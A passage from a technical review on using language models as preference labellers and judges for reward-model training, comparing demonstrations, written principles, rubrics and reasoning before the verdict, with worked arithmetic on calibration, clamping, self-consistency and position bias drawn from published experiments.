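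This is evidence that a summary can lose useful detail, but it doesn't establish that principles do. A persona describes a person, and the labeller still has to work out what that person would want from a response. The demonstrations also contained the model's reasoning about each choice, so they weren't examples alone. Ryan and colleagues also discarded pairs where the model guessed the user's choice wrongly, which removed many of the pairs where the user's taste differs from the model's. Those pairs are probably the most informative, whether they are summarised or shown as examples.

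Rubrics have produced more encouraging results. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model write criteria for each labelled pair, check whether a judge using them chose the preferred response, and revise them if the judge did not. They then selected criteria that differed in meaning, and the model grouped these under five headings. Rubrics from 70 pairs raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 6.5 points to 80.9%. A specialised reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%.

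Their baselines include a judge with five preference pairs in its prompt, which is nearly the comparison needed. But the rubrics are based on 70 pairs, so any advantage they have could come from the extra data. Seeing actual responses does seem to matter when writing rubrics, since *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) found that rubrics written from the request alone can make a judge less accurate. Other recent methods, such as *C2* (2026), use preference pairs to train the judge itself, so they are little help in choosing a prompt for an untrained one.

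### Cost, correction and lost detail

Principles are much cheaper to use than examples. If a labelled pair takes 500 tokens, 65 pairs add 32,500 tokens to every call, while five short principles add fewer than 100. Labelling 100,000 new pairs in both orders with the examples would take 6.5 billion extra tokens, which would cost about $4,400 at 68 cents per million, the average input price in Clifford and colleagues' experiments. Deriving a list of principles took them roughly 10,000 short calls, or about $7 by their estimates. Caching the repeated part of the prompt would make the examples considerably cheaper.

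People can also read principles and correct them. When Findeis and colleagues tested possible biases on larger datasets, the rule to select the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of the labels in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. A developer who sees that rule in a list can delete it, but the same bias spread over 65 demonstrations is easy to miss. Deleting the rule does not remove the labeller's own bias toward long answers. A rule that matches the labels may also only correlate with the raters' real reasons.

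Turning examples into principles doesn't reliably remove accidental patterns either. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that criteria derived from chosen and rejected responses can inherit quirks of those pairs, as may have happened with the Mistral responses. A principle at least puts the quirk in plain words, but a rater may have recognised something in the responses that nobody can put into ten words, and a labeller that sees only the principle can't recover it. Combining rules with decided cases, as Caputo proposes, could restore some of that detail.

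### An experiment that would settle it

A clean test needs prompts that differ in only one block, as *PReMISE* (2026) does when comparing sets of rubrics. The block would be empty, or contain k labelled pairs, principles derived from those pairs, or both. Trying 8, 32 and 128 pairs would show whether examples become less useful as the prompt grows. The same model should derive the principles and label new test pairs, with no reasoning before the verdict.

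If a fifth of verdicts change between two prompts, about 1,900 test pairs give a margin of error of 2 points. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with different training pairs, because one draw of pairs may happen to produce a good list of principles. GPT-4o's scores with derived principles had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across runs on the original AlpacaEval labels, so about ten draws would reduce the margin of error from this source to 2 points. On the reversed labels the standard deviation was 7.7 points, so the same margin would take nearly 60 draws.

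The labels should come from people whose taste differs from the model's in particular ways, because a labeller can do well on a fully reversed dataset just by reversing its own preferences. Running both prompts with shuffled training labels would show whether the labeller has learned the raters' taste from either one. The researchers should then read the pairs on which the two prompts disagree. If the examples do better mainly where no principle applies, the principles have left something out. If the principles do better mainly on requests unlike those in the examples, the labeller was probably copying accidental features of the examples.

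## When does reasoning before the verdict improve the labels?

Reasoning before the verdict helps most when one of the two responses has a fault that the labeller can find by checking, such as a wrong sum or a missed instruction. It helps much less when the choice is a matter of taste. Unlike examples and principles, reasoning gives the labeller no new information and only lets it work through what the prompt already contains. Most of the large gains in the literature come from tests with checkable faults, on pairs that researchers wrote or selected so that one response is clearly better.

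### Two calls instead of one

With chain-of-thought, the labeller first writes a rationale, and a second call produces the verdict from a prompt that includes it. The verdict can therefore draw on any reasoning in the rationale.

Suppose a user asks what each of four people owes on an £84 bill with a 15% tip. Response A explains the calculation in a friendly way but uses a 10% tip and gets £23.10. Response B gives only the correct figure, £24.15. A labeller that has to answer at once might well prefer Response A. If it first writes out that 84 × 1.15 is 96.60 and that a quarter of this is 24.15, the second call has the right figure in its prompt and only needs to compare the responses with it. Reasoning can also help a labeller apply written criteria, because the labeller can consider accuracy, then coverage, then tone, instead of weighing them all in one step.

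Each rationale is one of many that the model could have written. If x is the labelling prompt and r a rationale, the labeller's overall probability for response A is

$$P(A\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(A\mid x,r)$$

One rationale supplies a single term of this sum, so self-consistency estimates the sum by sampling several rationales and averaging the verdicts. If five rationales lead to probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.03 for A, the average is 0.78. Sampling only the last rationale would have given a probability of 0.97 for B.

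### The 438 comparisons in Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues tested reasoning on 438 comparisons, each with a conversation and two possible replies. They took 221 from an earlier Anthropic project, and by then models picked the better reply in well over 90% of those. They wrote the other 217 to be harder. Most of these concern subtle kinds of harm, and in some the worse reply is the evasive one.

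Bai and colleagues found that reasoning significantly improved the accuracy of the larger models, and that averaging over five rationales added a small further gain. They give the accuracies only in a plot. If averaging changed a tenth of the verdicts, the margin of error on its effect would be about 3 points, so the small gain could easily be chance. They also compared the labellers with reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and thought the trend suggested that labellers with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive.

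Researchers, not crowdworkers, supplied the labels in this test, which probably made reasoning look more useful. Someone who writes a pair to test a subtle harm has a reason for preferring one reply, and a labeller can work out that reason, whereas a crowdworker may choose quickly and for no reason that anyone could state. Some of the new comparisons also mark evasive replies as worse, though crowdworkers had tended to prefer them, so a labeller could score higher on this test while agreeing less with crowdworkers. Lee and colleagues, who used raters' labels, found an average gain of only 1.3 points from adding reasoning to their base prompts.

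Reasoning had a different effect in the earlier stage of Constitutional AI, where the model critiqued its own response before revising it. When Bai and colleagues compared revisions made with and without critiques, the critiques made small models' revisions more harmless but made no noticeable difference for large models. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally better than the original responses. One possible explanation for the difference between the stages is that a large model can remove harmful content without reasoning first, whereas comparing two subtly different replies is hard enough for reasoning to help.

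### Thinking and non-thinking versions of the same judge

The Qwen 3 models have a thinking mode that developers can turn on or off, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning without changing the model. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is accepted as better, and showed every pair in both orders.

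RewardBench has four groups of pairs. "Chat" contains ordinary requests, and in "Chat Hard" the worse response is often superficially attractive. "Safety" tests when an assistant should and should not refuse. "Reasoning" contains maths and code, where the better response is usually a correct solution and the worse one contains an error.

The next table shows how much each addition changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a plain prompt and no thinking. The average weights the four groups equally, and the last column shows total computation as a multiple of the plain prompt's.

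| Model | Addition | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Maths and code | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 7 demonstrations | +4.2 | +3.8 | +10.2 | −0.6 | +4.4 | 9.1× |
| 0.6B | Rubric | +7.0 | +0.2 | −3.8 | +0.2 | +0.9 | 1.3× |
| 0.6B | Thinking | +19.1 | +2.1 | +0.3 | +18.8 | +10.1 | 2.2× |
| 1.7B | 7 demonstrations | +2.8 | +5.5 | +8.2 | +0.3 | +4.2 | 8.1× |
| 1.7B | Rubric | +0.8 | +3.1 | +12.9 | −2.4 | +3.6 | 1.3× |
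| 1.7B | Thinking | +6.6 | +13.5 | +0.1 | +21.1 | +10.3 | 1.8× |
| 4B | 7 demonstrations | −0.8 | +9.3 | +7.5 | +2.1 | +4.5 | 8.2× |
| 4B | Rubric | −2.0 | +8.8 | +11.2 | +1.5 | +4.9 | 1.3× |
| 4B | Thinking | +1.0 | +18.7 | +3.5 | +19.0 | +10.5 | 1.8× |

Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at every model size, and for the two larger models it took less than twice the computation. Seven demonstrations raised accuracy by less than half as much and took more than eight times the computation. The model rereads the demonstrations for every pair, so caching them would greatly reduce the extra computation. Thinking adds text that the model has to generate one token at a time, so the delay usually grows by more than the computation does.

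Thinking raised accuracy on maths and code by 19 to 21 points at every model size. On ordinary chat, the gain shrank from 19 points to 1 as the models grew, because the 4B model was already right 95.1% of the time without thinking. On Chat Hard, the gain grew from 2 points to 19, so a judge seems to need some ability before thinking helps it reject an attractive but worse response. Even with thinking, the smallest model scored below 50% on both Chat Hard and Safety. If unreadable verdicts counted as errors, they explain why it scored below chance, and the model did about as well as guessing on the pairs where its verdict was readable.

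Thinking seems to help because the judge works out its own answer and compares the responses with it. When Jayarao and colleagues put a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the prompt of the non-thinking 4B judge, its accuracy rose by 8.6 points on maths and code and by 10.3 on Chat Hard, roughly half the gain from thinking. More computation alone doesn't account for the improvement. Combining several verdicts from the plain prompt, at three times the computation, gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points on average.

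Some of the gain comes from removing position bias. Without thinking, the 4B model changed its choice when the two responses were swapped on about 24% of a sample of maths and code pairs. It is right in one order and wrong in the other on each of these pairs, so they account for about 12 of the 23 points between its score and a perfect one. Thinking cut the share of such pairs to under 4%, which would account for about 10 of the 19 points gained. Averaging the labeller's probabilities over both orders probably recovers some of those points without reasoning, so a developer who does this should expect a smaller improvement from adding reasoning.

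Thinking also made some correct verdicts wrong. In a breakdown whose figures match the 4B model's, it corrected 22.5% of the verdicts on Chat Hard and turned 4.0% from right to wrong. On ordinary chat it corrected 2.7% and turned 1.8% wrong, a difference within the margin of error. Accuracy on maths and code without thinking is 81.6% in the same breakdown but 77.1% in the main results. Jayarao and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, and the true gain from thinking on maths and code may be nearer 15 points than 19.

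The pattern also held on a sample of translated pairs in 23 languages. Thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy by 20.3 points on maths and code, 10.9 on Chat Hard and 4.4 on Safety, but did not change its accuracy on ordinary chat.

### Why rubrics did better on safety

Thinking had the advantage except on safety. There, demonstrations beat it by 4 to 10 points at all three model sizes, and rubrics beat it with the two larger models. Jayarao and colleagues write that rubrics did better across model sizes, but the rubric lowered the smallest model's score from 47.8% to 44.0%, below its score with thinking.

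They attribute the success of rubrics to the task. Whether an assistant should refuse a request depends on someone else's policy, which a judge can't deduce by reasoning more. The judge can learn the policy from a rubric or infer it from solved examples. This fits the PaLM 2 results on harmlessness, where demonstrations helped more than reasoning.

However, Jayarao and colleagues prepared a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, an advantage that a developer may not be able to reproduce. The safety rubrics describe what a correct refusal contains, penalise hedging and warn against refusing harmless requests. A developer with a mixed collection of pairs would first have to work out which rubric applies to each one. The published results also cover thinking only with the plain prompt, so they don't show whether a judge that both thinks and uses a safety rubric would beat a judge that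 does only one of these.

### What happens when the explanation is removed

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* instead removes reasoning from judges that normally use it. In its main experiment, 13 models had to explain their comparison before choosing an answer or declaring a tie. In a second experiment, the same models had to give the verdict directly.

Both experiments used 650 questions with six answers each, and every judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they were much more alike. The hard set is closer to preference labelling for training, where both responses usually come from one model.

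The experiments measured instability, the share of pairs on which the verdicts in the two orders differ, and not agreement with people. Across the 13 judges, instability was strongly correlated with the error rate on RewardBench 2 (a rank correlation of 0.89), so more accurate judges also tended to be more consistent. But a prompt change that makes one judge more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate.

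On easy pairs, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent without an explanation. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest increase in instability, from 22.1% to 36.4%. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Qwen3-30B-A3B's instability rose from 41.3% to 64.9%, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 46.7% to 34.9%.

The paper attributes the mixed results on hard pairs to capability. On this account, weaker models need the explanation, while some of the strongest do as well or better without it. The figures only partly support this. Three of the six improvements from removing the explanation on hard pairs are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The other three belong to DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, which also improved on easy pairs. GPT-4o mini was among the least consistent judges on hard pairs, so asking for an explanation may make some models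 worse judges, whatever their ability. The test also did not remove all reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they answer whether or not the prompt asks for an explanation, which may be why their results changed fairly little on hard pairs.

The type of question made a clearer difference. The next table shows how many of the 13 judges became less consistent without an explanation.

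| Questions | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12 | 4 |
| Safety | 10 | 9 |
| Factuality | 7 | 9 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 7 | 8 |
| Precise instructions | 6 | 6 |

Almost every judge did better with an explanation on easy maths pairs, where one answer is often right and the other wrong. On hard maths pairs, nine of the 13 judges were more consistent without an explanation, probably because Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the same result in most of its six answers, so there was often no error to find. A judge that has to explain a choice between two correct solutions may settle on a minor feature of whichever it discusses first.

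A judge may also use different criteria each time it writes an explanation. To test this, the researchers had a judge write a rubric once for each question and then apply it to every pair of answers to that question. Instability fell by 16.1%. Fixed criteria may therefore provide some of the benefit people hope to get from reasoning, and they require one extra call for each question.

### Judges trained to reason, and how much effort to use

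A labeller that writes a rationale on request usually hasn't been trained to judge. In 2025 several groups began to train judges to reason, using reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final verdict. This training requires pairs with a known winner, which are easy to produce for maths but difficult for open-ended requests.

In *J1*, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) made both kinds synthetically. For an open-ended request, the losing response answers a slightly altered version of the request, so the judge can in principle identify what is wrong with it. They trained judges with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters, and the 32B judge beat the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on some benchmarks. The trained judges often wrote their own criteria or a reference answer before comparing the responses.

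Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained judges to follow a similar procedure. The judge first decides whether a request is a reasoning problem or chat. It solves a reasoning problem itself and checks the responses against its solution, while for chat it writes a rubric and applies it. These judges outperformed GPT-4o and much larger open models by up to 4.9% on average across three benchmarks.

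These results show that practice improves reasoning about pairs with a definite winner. They are weaker evidence about pairs on which raters differ. A judge trained on altered requests learns to notice when a response does not address the request, but that skill is little help in predicting whether people prefer a warm reply to a brisk one.

Training a judge to reason doesn't always make it more consistent, either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests JudgeLRM, a pair of judges that also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. On hard pairs, training lowered the 7B model's instability from 81.5% to 64.3% but raised the 3B model's from 68.7% to 75.7%. M-Prometheus, trained from the same two starting models on written assessments and comparisons, did better, at 52.8% and 49.0%. Among the hard pairs, the 7B JudgeLRM beat its M-Prometheus counterpart only in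 mathematics, and on easy maths pairs it was no more consistent than its starting model.

If a judge already reasons, making it reason for longer seems to add little. When the same researchers raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high, its consistency improved only slightly. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) also found almost no difference between low and medium effort, though their judges had the correct answers in the prompt and little room to improve. Neither experiment rules out larger benefits on pairs where the judge has to solve a difficult problem itself. The large gains from thinking with the Qwen models were measured against no reasoning at all.

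### Pairs with a checkable answer and pairs that turn on taste

These gains were concentrated in maths and code, which fits a more general result. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers on chain-of-thought and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Reasoning helped a lot with maths and logic and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Much of the benefit came from carrying out calculations and other symbolic steps correctly.

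They studied questions with right answers, not preferences. A similar distinction applies to preference labelling, because some pairs of responses differ in something the labeller can verify and others differ only in manner. Consistent with this, Norman and colleagues found that stronger models did much better on pairs with an objectively correct answer but were barely better at predicting experts' opinions.

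The effect of reasoning on a whole dataset then depends on the share v of its pairs that are checkable:

$$\Delta = v\,\Delta_{\text{checkable}} + (1-v)\,\Delta_{\text{taste}}$$

If reasoning adds 19 points on checkable pairs and nothing on the others, a dataset with 7% checkable pairs would show a gain of 1.3 points, which is the average gain Lee and colleagues found with their base prompts. PaLM 2 wrote much shorter rationales than a thinking model does, so the match proves nothing, but the arithmetic shows how a method can greatly improve one kind of label and hardly change the overall score. The difference between checkable and other pairs may also explain why reasoning helped PaLM 2 more reliably on summaries than on dialogue. A labeller can check a summary against the original post, but most dialogue pairs have no such text.

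Even when answers can be checked, the labeller has to be able to check them. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a labeller and told it to think thoroughly and compare the two responses before scoring them. Its choices matched human checkers' on 78% of pairs for open questions, 56% for maths problems and 48% for multiple-choice questions, the last no better than guessing. The labeller tended to reward detailed, well-presented answers. It could not always find the right answer itself, and it had trouble keeping to the intended order of solving the problem, checking each response and then scoring.

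Li and colleagues then split the task into stages. The labeller first compared the final answer in each response with a standard answer. A correct response beat a wrong one, and two wrong responses tied. The labeller judged the quality of the working only when both responses were correct. Agreement rose to 80% on maths and 82% on multiple choice, while the average labelling cost per prompt, with nine responses to compare, rose only from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan. They did not test a labeller without reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-3.5's rationales helped. A stronger model would need the standard answers less often, but it would have the same difficulty with problems it could not solve.

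Many real pairs combine both kinds of difference. For example, one reply to a medical question may give the right dose curtly, while another gives a slightly wrong dose with much more sympathy. Reasoning can find the error, but the labeller still has to weigh it against the tone. If a human rater missed the wrong dose and chose the kinder reply, a labeller that correctly chooses the other reply produces a better label but scores lower on agreement with the rater.

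## When does reasoning make the labels worse, and why?

Reasoning before the verdict makes labels worse when it introduces more errors than it corrects, which lowers agreement with people. It also makes them worse when it leaves the labeller far too confident in its choice. This overconfidence can distort the reward model while hardly affecting agreement, because agreement scores don't measure confidence. Most of the evidence comes from short rationales that models write on request, and the long reasoning of thinking models may behave differently.

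The better a labeller is without reasoning, the more it has to lose. Suppose that its direct verdicts match the human label on a share a of pairs. If reasoning corrects a share f of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share g of the right ones, agreement changes by

$$\Delta = f(1-a) - g\,a$$

PaLM 2 labels summaries with about 77% accuracy when given detailed criteria. At that accuracy, reasoning that corrects 20% of the wrong verdicts gains 4.6 points, but making 6% of the right verdicts wrong cancels the gain. At 95% accuracy, correcting 20% of the wrong verdicts gains only 1 point, and making about 1% of the right ones wrong is enough to cancel it.

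### Rationales that misread the responses

In the two-call procedure, the second prompt includes the rationale the labeller wrote in the first call, so a mistake in the rationale can carry over into the verdict. Lee and colleagues give two examples of such mistakes from the summary task.

The first case concerns a post by someone whose girlfriend has yet to start college and who fears that she will meet someone else there. One summary attributes the writer's insecurity to her "lack of college graduation". PaLM 2 rejected this summary on the grounds that it describes her as a graduate, which is almost the opposite of its meaning. It preferred the other summary, which describes the writer's worry correctly, so its verdict was probably right even though its rationale was false. With a demonstration in the prompt, PaLM 2 preferred the same summary, by 9 to 7 for overall quality, but for a different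 reason. It counted one omission three times, marking the rejected summary down under accuracy, coverage and overall quality for not mentioning that the girlfriend has yet to start college.

In the second case, the writer wants an adoption agency to refund the fee for two kittens that arrived with a parasite. Summary 1 includes a diagnosis of Giardia, while Summary 2 mentions only a parasite. In one run, PaLM 2 preferred Summary 2 and wrongly credited that summary with the Giardia diagnosis. Lee and colleagues consider the diagnosis made up. If so, PaLM 2 was also wrong in another run, where it preferred Summary 1 and described it as accurate.

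Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens or how many labels it makes wrong. To find out, a researcher could check a few hundred random rationales for false statements, correct each one by hand and run the second call again. If the verdicts rarely change, most of them didn't depend on the false statements. That is quite possible with PaLM 2, because both of these zero-shot rationales from its standard set-up begin with the verdict.

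### Why did averaging over rationales lower agreement?

Self-consistency lowered agreement on summaries, although the good rationales ought to offset an occasional bad one. Lee and colleagues sampled 16 rationales for each order of a pair and averaged the resulting probabilities. They varied the temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely next token. At a temperature of zero it never does, which is called greedy decoding.

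| Rationales | Temperature | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8 |

All four drops are larger than the 1 to 1.5 points that chance could plausibly produce with this many pairs. Agreement fell steadily as the temperature rose. Using four rationales instead of 16 changed the results by no more than 0.4 points, so sampling more than 16 would probably not have helped.

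Lee and colleagues suggest that sampled rationales are worse than greedy ones, although they found no common pattern when they read the rationales. The experiment can't separate the harm from sampling from the effect of averaging, because it has no condition with a single sampled rationale. Averaging may well have improved the labels, but not enough to offset the harm from sampling.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that sampled rationales lead to the right verdict 95% of the time on three fifths of the pairs, 60% of the time on another fifth and 30% of the time on the rest. Using one sampled rationale per pair gives an overall accuracy of 75%. Averaging over a great many raises accuracy to nearly 100% on the first two groups and lowers it to nearly zero on the last, for a total of about 80%. If a greedy rationale is right 82% of the time, averaging is about 5 points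 more accurate than one sampled rationale but still 2 points less accurate than the greedy one.

The most likely reason Bai and colleagues found a small gain from averaging over five rationales is that they compared the average with one rationale sampled at the same temperature. That comparison would measure the benefit of averaging but not any accuracy lost by sampling. This is a guess, because they do not give the temperature where they report the gain.

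The experiments also used different kinds of comparison, which could matter. Anthropic's researchers wrote the 438 comparisons themselves, and most of the harder ones depend on a particular fault, which the labeller could find each time it wrote an independent rationale. Crowdworkers often have no such definite reason for preferring one summary to another, so extra rationales may just add arguments for the wrong choice.

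The labellers also differed. When Bai and colleagues used reasoning to produce training labels, they chose a model already trained with RLHF and put hand-written examples of reasoning in its prompt. PaLM 2 had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and the prompt in the 78.0% baseline has no examples. RLHF usually makes a model's samples more alike, so a higher temperature may have damaged the RLHF model's rationales less than PaLM 2's.

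Testing one sampled rationale at each temperature on the summary pairs would resolve most of this uncertainty. If a single rationale at temperature 1.0 scores about 70%, averaging helps and the temperature causes the drop. If it scores about 73%, averaging does not improve these labels. Until then, a developer who wants to average should use a low temperature and check the result against a greedy rationale.

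### Verdicts that are too certain

Once a labeller has written "Response A is better", it will almost always answer A. Its probability for A then mostly reflects what it has just written and is a poor measure of how close the two responses were in quality. Bai and colleagues found that rationales typically stated a choice, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1 and made them poorly calibrated.

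The effect on the reward model follows from the training loss given earlier for soft labels. Let p be the label's probability for response A, and d the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The slope of the loss is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives the score gap that the label asks for:

$$d=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Label for A | Score gap |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
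| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 |

A label of 0.98 therefore requires a score gap, d, more than nine times as large as a label of 0.60 does. In reinforcement learning, a larger gap gives the policy more reward for moving towards the higher-scoring response. With a penalty of weight 1 on departures from the starting model, the ideal policy multiplies its odds of writing A instead of B by e^d, which equals p/(1−p). The factor is 49 for a label of 0.98 and 1.5 for 0.60. Developers often use a weaker penalty, which makes both factors larger.

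Bai and colleagues dealt with this by clamping, which moves any probability outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 20% to 80% improved results slightly, and 40% to 60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results. They write that without clamping, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses.

Clamping can't correct a label that favours the wrong response, because it doesn't change which response the label favours. It also can't restore the difference in confidence between obvious and close choices once reasoning has removed it. If reasoning gives 0.99 for an obvious choice and 0.98 for a close one, clamping turns both into 0.60. Averaging over several rationales can recover some of the difference, since different rationales are more likely to lead to different choices on close pairs, but it requires generating each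 rationale separately.

Overconfident labels may do less harm than the table suggests. A reward model learns from many similar pairs, and the earlier calculation with conflicting principles showed that it responds to their average label. If 80% of the labels for a certain kind of pair are 0.98 and the other 20% are 0.02, the average is 0.788, which corresponds to a reward gap of only 1.31. Extreme labels are mainly a problem when the labeller consistently makes the same choice on pairs where people would be divided. For example, a labeller that always prefers the sterner refusal would teach the policy to be stern.

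Poor calibration also doesn't fully explain why 40% to 60% worked best. If a labeller is right on 85% of pairs and its confidence doesn't indicate which ones, the calibrated label for its choice is 0.85, so 0.60 is too low. The labeller may have been much less accurate on the training pairs, where both responses came from the same model, and the calibrated label would then be lower. But clamping also weakened the harmlessness labels relative to the human helpfulness labels in the same mixture, which could have made the assistant less extreme even if the original labels were well calibrated. Bai and colleagues describe the improvement only qualitatively, so their results can't separate these explanations.

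### When small preferences disappear

Some judges rate each response on a scale instead of choosing between two. A judge's probabilities for the different ratings can contain a slight preference that its most likely rating hides. Suppose that a judge gives these probabilities to two responses:

| Response | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean | Most likely score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 4.4 | 4 |
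| B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 4.1 | 4 |

The most likely score is 4 for both responses, so a developer who uses it gets a tie, while the mean shows a slight preference for A. If the judge first writes a rationale concluding that each response is "a solid 4", nearly all the probability moves to 4, and the means become almost equal too.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether this happens. Their judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained for judging. They used 2,985 pairs of responses from RewardBench and the 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all the human raters agreed. Each judge rated the two responses separately on a scale of 1 to 9, rated both in one prompt, and chose between them. It did each task with and without first writing a brief explanation. A tie counted as half a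 correct answer.

The explanation narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's judgements. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of its separate ratings on RewardBench fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 with one. When it chose between responses, the figure fell from 0.065 to 0.002.

The next table shows how the explanation changed accuracy, in percentage points, when Wang and colleagues took the mean of the judge's probabilities.

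| Data | Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Prometheus 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Rate separately | −0.6 | −6.6 | −8.3 | −10.6 |
| RewardBench | Rate together | −0.5 | −4.7 | −2.9 | −0.3 |
| RewardBench | Choose | −1.9 | +5.6 | +4.8 | +20.9 |
| MT-Bench | Rate separately | +0.4 | −2.8 | −11.4 | −9.5 |
| MT-Bench | Rate together | −0.5 | +1.1 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| MT-Bench | Choose | +1.4 | +3.5 | +8.0 | +42.0 |

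The case that reasoning makes labels worse by removing gradation from the scores is strongest when judges rate responses separately. On RewardBench, explanations lowered performance by an average of 6.5 points when the mean score was used, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score, which ignores small preferences even without an explanation.

The ties also show how much information the small preferences contain. Without an explanation, GPT-4o gave both responses the same most likely score on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the right response had the higher mean score in 72% of these ties. A tie counts as half correct, so using the mean to break ties adds 0.17 × (72 − 50), or about 3.7 points, which is nearly all of the mean's 4-point advantage over the most likely score. For Llama, breaking ties this way accounts for 6.7 points of the mean's 7.1-point advantage.

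But a preference labeller usually chooses between two responses, and the explanation helped in seven of the eight cases where models did this. The 42-point gain for Prometheus is weak evidence of better judgement, because without an explanation it scored 33.4%, well below guessing. It was probably misusing the answer format. But Llama and Mistral also did better with an explanation on both datasets. Wang and colleagues think comparing two responses is hard enough for a small model that the help from reasoning outweighs the lost detail.

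The exception was GPT-4o on RewardBench, which fell from 90.5% to 88.6%. It lost 2.1 points on ordinary chat, 2.8 on hard chat and 2.3 on safety, but only 0.6 on maths and code. This fits the idea that a capable judge benefits from reasoning mainly when there is something to calculate. But GPT-4o gained 1.4 points on MT-Bench, so the RewardBench result doesn't establish a general rule about strong judges.

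More extreme probabilities could still affect a labeller that chooses between responses, because its choice depends on the average over the two orders. In the earlier worked example, response A got a probability of 0.70 in first place and 0.45 in second, which averages to 0.575, a weak preference for A. If reasoning pushes these to 0.97 and 0.02, the average is 0.495 and the label switches to B. The label then depends on which of two contradictory verdicts is slightly more extreme. PaLM 2 gave contradictory verdicts on 18% of summary pairs when it reasoned. If more extreme probabilities made it right on 50% of those pairs instead of, say, 60%, agreement would fall by 1.8 percentage points.

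Testing only on unanimous MT-Bench pairs may also understate how much reasoning worsens the labels. This leaves out the 682 of 1,814 pairs on which raters disagreed, where a labeller that reports a weak preference is most useful. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, argue that a single verdict discards information about how people differ, and they train judges to reproduce the spread of human ratings.

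### Criteria that are hard to put into words

A reader may know at once that one story is better than another without being able to explain why, and a labeller might have the same difficulty. If it has to write a rationale first, it may discuss features that are easy to name, such as length or structure, and then give a verdict that fits them. Asking for a direct answer would avoid this, because the labeller could use its preference without having to explain it.

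*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence for part of this account. Its benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. In 319 of them, the researchers set out to make the wrong response attractive, for example by using a stronger model's polished answer to a similar instruction. They tested GPT-4 with several prompts. The next table gives its accuracy, averaged over five groups of pairs, and how often it gave the same verdict when the two responses were shown in the opposite order.

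| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Same verdict in both orders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.2 | 90.6 |
| Written rules | 83.7 | 91.8 |
| Rules and reasoning | 80.2 | 88.3 |
| Rules and criteria that GPT-4 wrote for the instruction | 84.2 | 89.5 |
| Rules and GPT-4's own answer | 85.2 | 89.8 |

The rules were general, such as prioritising whether a response honestly carries out the instruction. They raised accuracy by 6.5 points, and adding reasoning to them then lowered it by 3.5. Demonstrations made no significant difference. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4's reasoning often favoured the response with better surface qualities even more strongly than its direct verdicts did.

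The loss of accuracy from reasoning is close to the margin of error, which is about 3.3 points if a tenth of the verdicts changed and about 4.7 if a fifth did. But accuracy fell in all five groups, by 1.0 to 6.5 points, which makes a real loss more likely.

The LLMBar results suggest that a labeller comparing two finished responses fills its rationale with whatever stands out in them. LLMBar's criterion fits in one sentence, and experts agreed with each other on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs, so reasoning should have done well there if its only problem were that some preferences are hard to explain. Asking GPT-4 to write its own answer to the instruction first did not lower accuracy, perhaps because that answer gave it a standard that the attractive response could not influence.

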